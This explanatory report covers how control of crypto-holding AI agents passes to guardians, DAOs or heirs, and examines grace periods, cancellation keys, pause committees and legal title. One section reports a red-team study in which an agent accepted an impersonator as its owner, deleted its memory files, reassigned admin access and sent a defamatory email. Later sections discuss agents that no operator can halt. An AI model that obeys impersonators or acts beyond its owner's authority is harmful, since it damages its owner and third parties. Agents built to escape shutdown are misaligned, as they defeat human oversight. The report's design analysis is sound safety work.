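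IPTF also describes a way to hide the guardians' identities. The account stores only a cryptographic commitment to the list of guardians, and guardians prove that they belong to it without revealing the list on the ledger. This makes it harder for an outsider to find out whom to bribe. If the guardians don't know one another either, it is harder for them to conspire, but also harder to organise a legitimate rescue. The owner has to leave the list where the successor can find it, and whoever finds it first will know who the guardians are.

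### Someone posing as the owner

An attacker may not need a trigger if the agent will hand over control on request. Shapira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents of Chaos*, using deployed agents that could manage files, send email and talk to people on Discord, a chat service. A researcher repeatedly asked one agent, Ash, for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID had not changed and refused again.

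The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, mainly because of the display name and the tone of the messages. It complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access.

The web version of *Agents of Chaos* adds that several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the case shows that the attack can work, but not how often. A researcher later used the same method to make Ash email a defamatory warning to its entire mailing list.

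Ordinary software can have the same flaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines the framework that the agents in the study used. OpenClaw's connection to Nextcloud Talk, another chat service, checked senders against a list of approved people and accepted either a permanent ID or a display name. Anyone could therefore pass as Alice by changing their display name to "alice". The connection to Telegram had a similar flaw with usernames. The fix was to identify senders only by permanent ID.

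A permanent ID still identifies an account, not the person using it. Shapira and colleagues also tested this by emailing two other agents, Doug and Mira, in the name of their owner, Andy, to say that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, but they checked the story by asking Andy's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. They also rejected all the other evidence the researcher offered, including photographs. Doug objected that the person making the claim was also choosing the proof. His reasoning was sound, but it would have shut out a real owner who had lost their accounts.

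For an agent with money, the better defence is not to let the agent decide who controls the account. The account's contract should accept a new signer only if the change is signed with the owner's key or approved by enough guardians, and the agent's key should not be able to change signers. An impostor might still talk the agent into making payments within its limits, but could not take over the account. An owner who loses their key then has to get the guardians' approval and wait, even if the agent can identify the owner.

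### Whether the agent's key should be able to cancel

A grace period protects a healthy agent only if someone can cancel the transfer, and the agent is usually the first to notice it. Letting the agent cancel creates a dilemma:

1. Some triggers are accidental or hostile, so a healthy agent needs a way to stop a transfer.
2. The contract cannot observe the agent. It recognises the agent only by a signature made with the agent's key.
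3. A thief who has copied the key can make the same signature.
4. The contract must therefore give the agent and the thief the same power to cancel.

Letting the agent's key cancel a transfer protects an honest agent from false triggers, as long as its messages get through, but it also lets a thief who has the key block every rescue. Without that power, a thief cannot stop the guardians, but an honest agent cannot stop them either when they are wrong or dishonest. Requiring a report from a trusted execution environment (TEE) along with the signature makes it harder for a thief to cancel, since the thief would also have to forge the report. But an attacker who has manipulated the agent's reasoning could still get it to cancel with a genuine report attached.

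The dilemma matters only when something slows the thief down, because a thief whose stolen key has no spending limit will empty the account before any recovery takes effect. If the example agent's key can spend $5,000 a day, ignoring the loan, the thief takes $5,000, the guardians immediately start a recovery with a 24-hour grace period, and the thief takes another $5,000 before it ends. The thief's total is $10,000 if the key cannot cancel the recovery, but if it can, the thief keeps cancelling and takes the full $40,000 in eight days.

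Whether the key should be able to cancel a trigger depends on how likely accidental triggers and theft are. Suppose there is one accidental trigger a year, which costs $500 if nobody cancels it. Letting the key cancel avoids that cost but adds an average of $300 a year in stolen money if the yearly chance of theft is 1%, or $600 if it is 2%. It therefore saves money at 1% but not at 2%.

Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, prove that no rule for identifying an owner by keys, passwords or other credentials is best in every situation. Each credential may be in the hands of the owner, an attacker, both or neither. Suppose one rule requires two keys and another requires only the first. Only the one-key rule works if the owner loses the second key, and only the two-key rule works if a thief copies the first. Except for trivial rules that ignore the credentials, any two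 rules that are not equivalent each work in some situation where the other fails. A designer therefore has to estimate how likely loss and theft are and choose accordingly.

Their proof assumes that messages can take any length of time to arrive, in which case exchanging messages with the owner adds no security that a single set of credentials could not provide. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal, 2024) studies systems that do rely on such exchanges, such as a bank that emails a customer about a payment and gives them time to react. A grace period works the same way, and it helps only if the warning and the objection both arrive in time. An attacker who can block messages for the whole period removes its benefit, whichever key can cancel the transfer.

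### A separate cancellation key

Giving the power to cancel to a different key, which the principal holds, partly solves this problem. *Phoenix* (Kirstein, Grossman and colleagues, 2021) describes how this idea developed in *vaults*, contracts that delay each withdrawal so that the owner can cancel it. In the earliest design, the same key made and cancelled withdrawals. A later design added a second key for cancelling, which was seldom used and harder to steal. But the owner could not replace a stolen withdrawal key, and so had to cancel the thief's withdrawals indefinitely.

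Phoenix has two tiers of keys. Everyday keys start withdrawals, and can cancel only the ones they started. Protected keys, kept somewhere like a bank safe, can cancel any withdrawal, add new keys and remove everyday ones. Removing a stolen everyday key also cancels all its pending withdrawals, so the owner has to open the safe only once.

The example agent could hold an everyday key while its owner held a protected key, which alone could cancel a handover. A thief with the agent's key could then not block a legitimate handover. But if the guardians were hostile, an honest agent could only alert the owner, who would have to respond within 24 hours. *Phoenix* similarly requires an owner to check the vault at least once in every delay period.

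*Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Signature Lifting* (2023) proposes a way to protect cryptocurrency from thieves with quantum computers. It argues for a one-year challenge period, so that owners have time to notice an attempted theft and gather what they need to contest it. A year may suit coins that nobody plans to spend, but it is too long for an agent whose loan can fail within hours. If the agent is orphaned, no challenge period is long enough, because the only person who could cancel the transfer is gone.

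### Freezing the assets during a dispute

In Phoenix, a thief who stole a protected key could create new everyday keys and start one withdrawal after another. The owner would have to cancel each one in time, because a single missed withdrawal could empty the vault. The thief could also cancel the owner's withdrawals, and both would keep paying fees.

To end this contest, Phoenix lets anyone with a protected key lock the vault until a chosen date, which they can later postpone but not bring forward. Kirstein and colleagues expect the date to end up far in the future, leaving both the thief and the owner with nothing. They argue that the lack of profit should deter thieves.

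A freeze like this would harm the example agent unless it still allowed payments into the loan. It would also give a dishonest guardian a way to stop a healthy agent from trading. Limiting the freeze to, say, three days and then holding a new vote of the guardians would contain that damage. The extra rules require more code, which can have bugs. Kirstein and colleagues checked their prototype with a verification tool and found a bug that an attacker could have used to disable the vault. They fixed the bug and ran the prototype only on a local test network.

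### Deposits that false reporters lose

*Reactive Key Loss Protection in Blockchains* offers a useful model of claims and challenges in the form of a contract for recovering money after someone loses a key or sends funds to a mistyped address, even if they made no backup. The claimant commits to a claim and then reveals it, and the claim either succeeds or is challenged. Committing first prevents others from copying the claim and submitting it before the claimant does. A challenge from the old key does little harm when the key is truly lost, but a thief who has the old key could use a challenge to defeat an honest claim.

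Deposits would make false claims expensive. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* assumes that holders of key shares seek their own profit, and uses a contract that collects deposits from them to influence their behaviour. An earlier project, Randao, confiscates the deposit of any participant who fails to submit a valid secret.

Suppose a guardian gains G from a successful false report and loses a deposit D if the agent refutes it, which happens with probability p. The report is unprofitable on average if

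D > G × (1 − p) / p

When p is 0.9, a deposit of $2,222 is enough to deter a guardian who expects $20,000 from a conspiracy. An honest guardian who could earn 4% elsewhere loses about $89 a year by tying up that money. If the conspirators can also silence the agent and reduce p to 0.1, the deposit would have to exceed $180,000, three times the value of the account. Deposits therefore work well against simple lies but poorly against attackers who can actually silence the agent.

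Guardians who put down a deposit against false reports can lose it for honest ones. If an agent crashes and recovers an hour after a guardian reports it, the report was still true when it was made. The contract should therefore take the deposit only if it can establish that the agent was working at the time of the report, for example from a transaction already on the ledger. A thief with the agent's key could still produce such a transaction, so a guardian who honestly reports the agent as silent after a theft risks losing $2,222. Rewarding guardians for true reports would offset this risk but make false reports more profitable.

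### Sending assets only to an address fixed in advance

If a transfer can go only to an address that the owner chose beforehand, someone who falsely reports a failure cannot send the money to themselves. A false report instead gives the right successor control too early. This removes most of the motive for outsiders and guardians to trigger a false transfer, but not the successor's motive. The nominee in *ERC-8181* is in this position, since only a simple timeout prevents the nominee from taking control of the account.

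The successor's address can go out of date if the successor dies or loses the key to it, so someone must be able to change it. That power gives attackers another target. Only the owner's key should be able to change the address, and the change should take effect after a delay long enough for the guardians to object.

Some designs fix the destination by signing the transfer in advance. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues note that these transactions can become unusable, because fees rise over the years and the owner may already have spent the coins listed in the transaction.

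### Limiting how often the agent can cancel

A builder can also soften the dilemma by letting the agent's key cancel one transfer every 30 days, while the owner's key can cancel at any time. With the $5,000 daily limit and 24-hour grace period from above, the rules compare as follows:

| Agent's key can cancel | After an accidental trigger | If the guardians are dishonest | Most a thief with the key can take |
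|---|---|---|---|
| Always | The agent stays in control | They fail unless they silence the agent | $40,000 |
| Never | The agent loses control unless the owner cancels | They succeed unless the owner cancels within 24 hours | $10,000 |
| Once in 30 days | The agent stays in control the first time | They need a second attempt, so the owner has up to 48 hours | $15,000 |

With one accidental trigger a year and a 2% chance of theft, the limited rule costs about $140 a year, of which $100 is extra stolen money and $40 comes from the occasional second trigger within 30 days. That compares with $600 for always allowing cancellation and $500 for never allowing it. If accidental triggers come in clusters, as outages often do, second triggers will cost more than $40. Even if every accidental trigger were soon followed by another, the limited rule would cost no more than $600.

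## Who should receive control, and what happens when nobody can

A handover can follow every rule and still fail because the successor does nothing. A named person may be in hospital, a committee may have no one who understands loans, and a voting body may never reach its quorum. The owner has to choose a successor before knowing which of these problems will matter.

### Five kinds of successor

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

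| Successor | Speed | Competence | Accountability | Chance of being absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | Minutes to days | Varies with the person | Strong, since everyone knows whom to ask | High, since one illness or lost key is enough |
| Guardian committee | Hours to days | Can combine several people's skills | Shared among known members | Low if members are independent |
| DAO | Usually weeks | Varies with who votes | Weak, since no voter answers for the result | High if few members vote |
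| Shared fund of last resort | Minutes if it has money and fixed rules, otherwise days | Good only for cases its rules cover | Falls on whoever runs it | Low, but it may run out of money |
| Another agent | Seconds | Similar to the failed agent | Falls on its owner, if it has one | Low unless both agents depend on the same services |

On the earlier figures, a single successor fails to respond in time 10% of the time, while a 3-of-5 guardian committee fails less than 1% of the time. The owner can name a second successor who may act if the first misses a deadline. That reduces the chance of having no successor to 1%, provided that the two are not unavailable for the same reason, such as travelling together. But the second successor has to wait for the deadline to pass, so this arrangement suits an idle treasury better than a risky loan.

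A committee can include people the owner trusts and people who understand the agent's work. But if the owner chooses three relatives and two experienced traders and sets a 3-of-5 rule, the relatives can approve a transfer without consulting either trader. The owner could require at least one trader's approval, but then the transfer fails if both traders are away.

A second agent could add collateral to the loan within seconds. But if both agents run on the same host or use the same language model, one outage can stop both, and text that manipulates the first may also manipulate the second. The second agent also needs a successor, so the line of succession must eventually end with a person or a group. It would be safer to make the second agent a caretaker, with a key that only lets it pay into the loan.

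### How a slow vote can lose the loan

The theft from KelpDAO's bridge in April 2026 left a detailed record of how long a large DAO takes to move money. The thief had sent some of the proceeds to Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum whose token holders govern it by vote. On 21 April, three days after the theft, Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,765.67 ether there, according to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). Only a vote of the DAO could release it. Aave Labs' *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* (2026), a proposal to use the ether to compensate victims, set out this timetable:

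| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Forum discussion | 7 |
| Non-binding vote | 7 |
| Delay before the binding vote | 3 |
| Binding vote | 14 |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 |
| Sending the result to Ethereum | At least 7 |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 |
| Total | About 49 |

Suppose a DAO with this timetable is the example agent's only successor. The agent stops on 1 March, owing $46,000 against $60,000 of security, and a member immediately proposes paying $10,000 into the loan. Ether rises 4.3% over the next week, bringing the debt to $48,000 on 8 March. Outsiders close the loan that day, just as the forum discussion ends. The binding vote opens on 18 March. If it passes, the DAO can first make the payment on 19 April, six weeks after the loan was closed.

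A simple model shows how much the delay matters. If the price of ether moves at random with no trend, the chance that the debt reaches $48,000 at some point within T years is about

P = 2 × [1 − Φ(ln(48,000 / D) / (σ√T))]

where D is the current debt, σ is the yearly volatility of the price, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With an assumed volatility of 60% and no interest, the results are:

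| Time before the successor can act | Debt starts at $40,000 | Debt starts at $46,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Almost zero | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 day | Less than 0.01% | 18% |
| 7 days | 3% | 61% |
| 49 days | 41% | 85% |

These figures describe an ordinary market. In a sharp rise, like the one assumed earlier with a 10% risk per hour, even a day is too long. The average loss from waiting 49 days with a debt of $46,000 is only about $2,030, because liquidation costs $2,400 and the DAO can still recover the other $49,600 later. The same delay would cost far more if the agent held a position that could lose its entire value.

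Arbitrum's real vote took at least as long as planned. According to Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), people with court judgments against North Korea served a notice on "Arbitrum DAO" on 1 May to stop it moving the ether. A week later a judge allowed the vote on the condition that the ether went to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC and stayed there while the court considered the case. The forum's vote roundup, *26 May, 2026* (2026), gave 28 May as the closing date, 37 days after the freeze. The final waiting periods would add about 18 days.

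A delegate in the *[Constitutional] AIP* discussion acknowledged that delay also cost users of Aave, a lending service, who kept paying interest while the ether stayed frozen, but still preferred to spend a few more days getting the details right. Slow review does catch discrepancies. Another delegate in *[Constitutional] AIP* noticed that the prepared transaction would send 0.05 ether less than the proposal stated, and a second participant worked out that the difference probably covered the transaction fee. Such careful review makes sense when deciding who finally receives $70 million, but it is too slow for a payment that has to arrive within hours.

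### DAOs that cannot decide

A DAO may also fail to reach a decision. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, examined 54 DAOs that vote on a blockchain and whose tokens have a market price. Members can vote directly or delegate their votes. In the median DAO, the votes cast on recent proposals amounted to 4.3% of the token supply. Only 25 of the 54 had completed a vote in the previous year.

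In 11 of the DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the voting power that members had delegated. These DAOs could not accept control of an agent unless members first delegated more votes. Another 38 had a quorum that their delegates could reach, and in 24 of those the largest delegate could reach it alone. That delegate might still lose the vote, since a proposal also needs enough support to pass. But an owner who names one of these 24 DAOs as successor may be relying on one person, whom the owner did not choose and may not know.

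Low turnout is common but not inevitable. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) found that a median of 4.16% of members had ever voted or made a proposal, and that smaller DAOs tended to have higher participation. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found average participation of about 64% of voting power among DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain. The studies measure participation differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the voting system matters. An owner considering a DAO should compare the turnout in its last few votes with its quorum.

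A proposal can fail even when almost nobody opposes it. On the Cardano blockchain in 2026, 129 representatives voted for a repayment of 103,000 ada, Cardano's currency, and five voted against. According to DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time*, the yes votes made up 65.2% of the representatives' voting power, just short of the 67% required. The no votes made up about 1%, so the request seems to have failed mainly because other representatives did not vote.

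Abracadabra, a lending project that once held more than $6 billion, shows how an inactive DAO can fall under the control of whoever remains. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the DAO's quorum was 3 billion SPELL tokens, although the proposal to close the project put the total supply at just over 1 billion. Nobody could correct the quorum on the voting site because the former team members who held the administrative keys were unreachable. The proposal therefore declared a new quorum of 300 million tokens, worth about $26,000.

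Two addresses voted in October 2026. One belonged to the proposal's author, who cast 100 million votes, mostly with tokens bought with money from a wallet labelled as the project's treasury. The other 296 million votes came from that wallet. The project treats the proposal as passed, but the voting site still shows it as rejected.

If this DAO had been an agent's successor, a contract that applied the original quorum would have left the assets stuck, and one that accepted the new quorum would have given them to whoever controlled the treasury wallet. An owner can avoid both results by fixing the quorum in the contract and naming a fallback, such as a second committee that takes control if the DAO does not reach a valid decision within 60 days.

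### Emergency councils

Arbitrum's Security Council avoided the delay because any nine of its 12 members could act without a vote. The council replaced one of the network's contracts with a version that could send a transaction in the thief's name, used it to move the ether, and then restored the original. If each member has a 90% chance of responding in time, a 9-of-12 council reaches its threshold about 97% of the time, slightly less often than a 3-of-5 committee.

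The same power could move anyone's assets. In the replies to *Security Council Emergency Action*, one participant pointed out that nine people could change the basic rules of a network that secured billions of dollars, and that Aave's ordinary governance had been too slow to adjust its risk settings during the same crisis. Others asked the council to publish the conditions under which it would act again. Madhwal and colleagues say that the quality of an emergency body depends on the limits of its power, how long its interventions last, and whether an ordinary vote can review it or replace its members.

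Council members may also want legal protection before they act. In the release proposal, Aave Labs agreed to cover any claims against them over the freeze, with no upper limit, except for wilful misconduct or fraud. The guardians of a $100,000 account are unlikely to get such a promise, so they may be harder to recruit.

For an agent, Arbitrum's division of work is more useful than its unlimited emergency power. A few guardians could hold the limited emergency powers described earlier, while a slower body decides who receives the account. If that body fails to decide, the loan is at least safe in the meantime.

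### A shared fund of last resort

A shared fund can help before anyone gains control of the account. If the lending contract accepts security from any address, the fund could add $10,000 in security to the example agent's loan and claim the money back from the eventual successor. Participants in Arbitrum's discussion suggested a similar arrangement, in which someone would lend the victims 30,765 ether immediately and take repayment from the frozen ether once the vote passed.

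The closest large example is DeFi United, a relief fund that blockchain companies and DAOs set up after the KelpDAO theft. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* says the fund had secured more than $300 million by 30 April, 12 days after the theft. But some contributors had a direct interest in the rescue. Aave's DAO was among the main donors, and The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* says the theft had left Aave with about $190 million in bad debt. The owner of one failed agent could not expect a similar response.

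A fund for agents would therefore need rules and money in place beforehand, with large reserves because many agents can fail at once. If a cloud outage stopped 1,000 agents that each needed $10,000, the fund would have to pay out $10 million within hours. Owners might also keep too little security if they expected a rescue, so the fund should charge a fee for each rescue.

### When the agent works but its principal is gone

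An orphaned agent keeps managing its loan, so a seven-week vote on its future may do little harm. But it has nobody to correct its mistakes, receive its profits or answer for what it does.

Hu and Fangting imagine a system for finding that person in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*. Its centrepiece is ERC-42424, a fictional Ethereum standard written as a draft dated 20 February 2035. They developed the idea by having language models play two sides, one designing rules for human control and the other looking for ways around them.

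The fictional standard requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. It applies when the owner dies or loses the wallet, or when a DAO that owns the agent can no longer reach a quorum. After a death, succession works as follows:

1. A public registry records the death, which opens a period in which the heir can claim the agent.
2. If the heir does not claim it, people whom the system has verified as human vote on a new owner.
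3. If the vote does not reach a quorum, the agent passes to a commons, a body that holds it for the community, much as ownerless property can pass to the state.

The agent keeps trading throughout. In the example, the owner's daughter might have 90 days to claim the agent while it kept managing the loan. If she never learned of it, strangers would choose its next owner.

Evidence on DAO turnout suggests that many agents would reach the last step, because few people have a reason to vote on who should own a stranger's agent. The commons would then need somebody to sign for the assets and check the agents' behaviour. If it made every decision by vote, it could also fail because of low turnout. It would work better with a small paid staff with the power to sell an agent's positions and shut it down.

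### Proof of death and proof of humanity

The fictional standard depends on knowing that an owner has died, but does not specify who may declare the death. Hu and Fangting mention death certificates, trusted witnesses, groups of signers, outside data services and inactivity tests. They describe three dangers. A false report could transfer the agents of a living owner. Someone who benefits from a dead owner's agents could suppress a true report. Most seriously, an automatic payment on a person's death could give someone else a reason to kill them. Ordinary wills and life insurance create that motive too, but they usually involve a person who can investigate before paying.

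Proposed safeguards include several independent witnesses who put down deposits, a period in which an owner presumed dead can object, and a delay before the transfer. These reduce the risk of error, but each depends on another institution that people have to trust. A worldwide registry may be unnecessary for a small account, because guardians who know the owner can confirm the death themselves.

The standard also has to establish that the owner and heir are human, since an agent could otherwise name another of its own wallets as heir. It assumes that reliable systems for this will exist by 2035, such as registries of unique people or credentials that prove someone is human without revealing their name. Hu and Fangting's central finding is that the contest between their two sides never settles, because each new safeguard creates something new to attack. The standard's greatest weakness is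 its dependence on the system that identifies humans, since an agent might satisfy every formal rule even though the human owner on record was false. Stricter checks would make this harder, but would also make a false identity more valuable.

This problem matters less when an owner chooses an heir they know personally, and most when nobody has met the owner, which is also when outsiders most need to know who is responsible. Even a human heir may not know what the agent is doing, so proof of humanity does not show that anyone is supervising it.

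### The argument for mandatory human succession

Hu and Fangting's case for inheritance can be set out as an argument:

1. An agent without an owner can cause harm for which nobody answers.
2. The blockchain gives nobody a way to stop it.
3. When an owner disappears, there are three choices: terminate the agent, emancipate it so that it has no owner, or pass it to a new human owner.
4. Termination fails because nobody can stop the agent, and emancipation fails because nobody would answer for it.
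5. Every agent must therefore have a human successor.

The worry that an unsupervised agent will cause harm is reasonable, but the evidence is limited. Hu and Fangting argue that such an agent will drift as its memory grows and people replace its language model, and that markets will favour whatever behaviour keeps it funded. They point to Spore.fun, whose agents developed different views after exposure to social media. But Spore.fun's developers were still present, so it does not show what happens after an owner disappears. Qu and colleagues add that responsibility becomes hard to trace when an agent changes its methods and copies itself.

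People can be responsible for an agent even when they are hard to trace. Qu and colleagues note that the law currently holds developers, deployers or operators liable for what AI software does. They suggest keeping some liability for people who benefit from releasing an agent, especially if they left out required safeguards. They also consider giving agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine an agent or require it to carry insurance. Because full legal personhood could let deployers escape blame, Qu and colleagues prefer enforceable claims on the agent's funds combined with continued liability for the people behind it. An agent with enough insurance could compensate its victims even if nobody took control of its assets.

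The claim that nobody can stop an agent is too broad. Hu and Fangting mention that halting one contract, The DAO, took a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network in 2016. But Arbitrum's council moved a thief's ether within days, without the thief's key. The example agent holds its $100,000 in stablecoins, which the issuer may be able to freeze, and its host can switch off its server. The claim is strongest for an agent that holds ether on Ethereum itself and can start new copies faster than anyone can shut them down. Qu and colleagues call this the condition for persistence. Even such an agent would struggle if companies refused to sell it computing.

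Termination can also work if the owner plans for it. An orphaned agent still follows its instructions, so it can close its own affairs. For example, it could start to wind down if the owner leaves the yearly challenge described earlier unanswered for six months. While the debt is $40,000, the agent could repay it from the free funds, send the $60,000 of security to an address the owner chose beforehand, and stop. An heir would then receive only the money and would not have to take over the agent. A manipulated agent might not follow the plan, so guardians should be able to carry it out instead.

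The argument therefore supports a narrower rule, that an owner should arrange either a successor for the agent or a way to close it down without one. The case for mandatory inheritance is strongest when closing the agent would harm people who depend on it, such as customers whose paid work is half finished.

### Refusal, voluntary compliance and personhood

Nobody can force every agent on an open blockchain to follow a standard. Hu and Fangting acknowledge that their rule would bind only those who accept it. Qu and colleagues likewise expect regulation to reduce lawful releases of independent agents but not anonymous ones. A voluntary rule would do little to stop someone from releasing an ownerless agent on purpose, but it could prevent many accidental releases. An owner who dies without a plan probably didn't mean to leave an agent ownerless, and might have named an heir if a wallet company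 had asked at sign-up.

An heir may also refuse. The example account is worth $60,000 after its debt, so most heirs would want it, but an agent with unfinished contracts or angry customers could cost its heir more than it was worth. Hu and Fangting leave open what happens to an agent that nobody will accept. One answer is to let an heir take the assets and close the agent down without agreeing to run it. If no heir wants to do that either, a shared fund could pay a professional to close the agent down.

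A deeper objection is that an agent may not be something anyone should inherit. Cyan and Ruderman, in *ERC-8181*, argue that AI systems that have lasting memories and relationships and produce original work need infrastructure that treats them as potential persons, not as property. They think an agent needs a stable identity to take responsibility for its actions. Hu and Fangting ask whether an agent should have a say in its own succession, but leave the question open.

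If an agent were a person, its former owner could not leave it to a relative the way they could leave a car. But that would not decide who should receive the $100,000, which in the example belongs to the owner. It also would not rule out supervision, since a person can have a legal guardian without being property. Cyan and Ruderman's own design includes a nominee who can take over after a long silence. The objection is therefore stronger against inherited ownership than against a duty to name someone who can take over.

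### A pause that comes before earning and copying

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki approaches the problem from the other end, by asking what should exist before anyone builds an agent that is hard to stop. Suzuki's experimental agent stops if any one of four things fails:

- The Solana blockchain stops producing blocks.
- The agent's account runs out of money.
- The operator switches off the program that produces its proofs, or stops paying its transaction fees.
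- The holder of a separate key stops signing the data that the agent receives.

Each planned improvement removes or weakens one of these controls. If the agent earns and spends its own money, the person who funds it can no longer stop it by withholding payments. If a protected chip holds the agent's key or several parties share the key, the operator loses control. If a committee signs the data, no single keyholder can stop the agent. Together, these changes would create a self-funding agent that no single operator can halt, and adding the ability to reproduce would let it copy itself.

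Suzuki concludes that developers must create a way to vote for a pause before they build agents that both earn and reproduce. A quorum of the committee that signs the agent's data could then suspend an agent that someone reported. Developers may not be able to add a pause later. On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the experiment's current blockchain programs, so nobody can add a pause to them.

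The argument for a pause holds even if the case for mandatory inheritance fails, because a pause does not require proof that an owner has died or that an heir is human, and it can stop a misbehaving agent whose owner is still alive. But nobody has built this pause mechanism, and the committee that votes on pauses could become as inactive as any DAO. The committee could also pause a healthy agent by mistake, so a pause, like any other freeze, should still allow payments into the loan.

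To guard against an absent committee, the agent's permission to trade could expire every 90 days unless the committee renewed it. In the week before expiry, the example agent could repay its loan and send the remaining money to the address its owner had chosen. Even a healthy agent would close if the committee was inactive, but the owner or heir would still receive the money.

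## Legal title and authority after a handover

A successor who can sign for an agent's account controls the assets in it, but may not own them or have the right to deal with them for the owner. A blockchain, for example, checks only that a transaction is signed with the right cryptographic key. Lawyers call ownership *title*. *Authority* is the power to act for someone else in a way that binds them. A parking attendant who holds a customer's keys controls the car, but the customer still has title to it, and the attendant has authority to park it but not to sell it.

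Suppose the example agent owes $46,000 of ether against its $60,000 of security when a cloud outage cuts it off for two days. The agent itself still works. Three of the five guardians take control under the account's rules and decide to close the loan. They hurriedly sell $48,300 of the stablecoins that secure it for only $46,000 of ether, which they use to repay the debt. The sale reduces the account's value from $54,000 to $51,700. The next day ether falls by 10%, so repaying the debt then would have cost only $41,400. The owner, who was travelling, objects to both the takeover and the sale.

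### How US law defines control

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model commercial law that US states adopt with their own changes. Its 2022 amendments added Article 12, which covers *controllable electronic records*, a category that can include blockchain tokens. New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026. According to Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026), more than 30 other jurisdictions had adopted the amendments in some form. Morgan Lewis' *New York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments* (2026) notes that several states had not.

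*Control of Controllable Electronic Record*, a statute published by the New York State Senate, sets three conditions for control. A person must have the power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record. They must have the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control. They must also be able to show readily that they have these powers, for example with a cryptographic key. A presentation published by the Maine Legislature compares control to possession of a physical object.

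An owner's power can be "exclusive" even if the account contains a rule that will transfer control later, so a timeout does not deprive the owner of control while the agent is working. Two people who must both sign can also each have exclusive power. But if a guardian can act alone and the owner can act only with the guardian, the owner's power is not exclusive.

The wording is hard to apply to a committee in which any three of five guardians can act. Each guardian needs two others, but no particular two, so the exception for lopsided arrangements does not seem to apply and all five may share control. A court could decide differently if it treated the other four guardians as a single party, because those four can act without the fifth.

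The conditions also refer to a person, which in law includes companies but not software. An owner who can withdraw the money or replace the agent's key probably has control even while the agent is trading. If the only key is inside an enclave and nobody can replace it, perhaps no person has control.

After the handover in the example, the guardians have control. The owner also has control if the guardians have acknowledged that they hold it on the owner's behalf. Article 12 does not oblige them to acknowledge this, and an acknowledgement does not by itself create a duty to the owner. An owner should therefore get guardians to sign an agreement beforehand that includes the acknowledgement and sets out their duties.

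### Who owns the stablecoins that the guardians sold

Taking control did not make the guardians owners. Under Article 12, other law mostly determines who acquires rights in a record, according to the New York State Senate's *Rights in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record, and Controllable Payment Intangible*.

The trader who bought the stablecoins has a stronger position. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 12-102* defines a *qualifying purchaser* as someone who obtains control for value, in good faith and without notice of another person's property claim. Such a buyer takes the record free of those claims. An honest trader could therefore probably keep the stablecoins even if the guardians had no authority to sell them, and the owner would have to pursue the guardians instead. This protection would not cover a buyer who knew about the dispute, or a successor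 who received the account as a gift and so gave no value.

Article 12 excludes deposit accounts, electronic money and investment property, so whether it covers a stablecoin depends largely on how a court classifies that coin. A stablecoin may also carry a right to collect a dollar from its issuer. The buyer may take that right subject to the owner's claim unless the right belongs to one of two categories that Article 12 treats like the record itself. If the guardians sold through an automated exchange contract, it is also unclear who the purchaser was.

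The UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* settles much less. It provides that a thing can be property even if it is neither a *thing in possession*, such as a car, nor a *thing in action*, such as a debt that a creditor can enforce in court. English law traditionally divided personal property into these two categories, and crypto tokens fit neither well. The Act came into force on 2 December 2025 and covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not Scotland.

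The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026) describes the result as a third category of property. The Act's single operative section does not list which assets qualify, define control or specify who owns an asset after a transfer. The owner in the example could rely on the section to answer an objection that tokens cannot be property, but would need other law to win a claim against the guardians or the buyer.

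### What ends a guardian's authority

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a computer program cannot be one, so a court is more likely to treat the example agent as its owner's tool. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The guardians, however, can be legal agents if they have agreed to act for the owner.

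Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces part of a summary of US agency law that courts often follow. An agent's actual authority ends when the principal revokes it or the agent gives it up. It also ends when the principal loses capacity, or when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer consents. The principal's death ends it too, but only once the agent has notice of the death.

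The rule on death is a problem for designs in which guardians take over an orphaned agent because its owner has died. Once the guardians learn of the death, they lose any authority they had as the owner's agents, though they can still sign transactions. They need a source of authority that outlasts the owner, such as a will, a trust or a company. A power of attorney is not enough, because even a *durable* one, which survives the owner's incapacity, generally ends at death.

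Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice* provides that when someone acts in good faith under a durable power of attorney, without actual knowledge that the principal has died, the act generally binds the principal's successors. If the guardians held such a power and repaid the loan on Monday, not knowing that the owner had died on Sunday, the heirs would probably have to accept the repayment.

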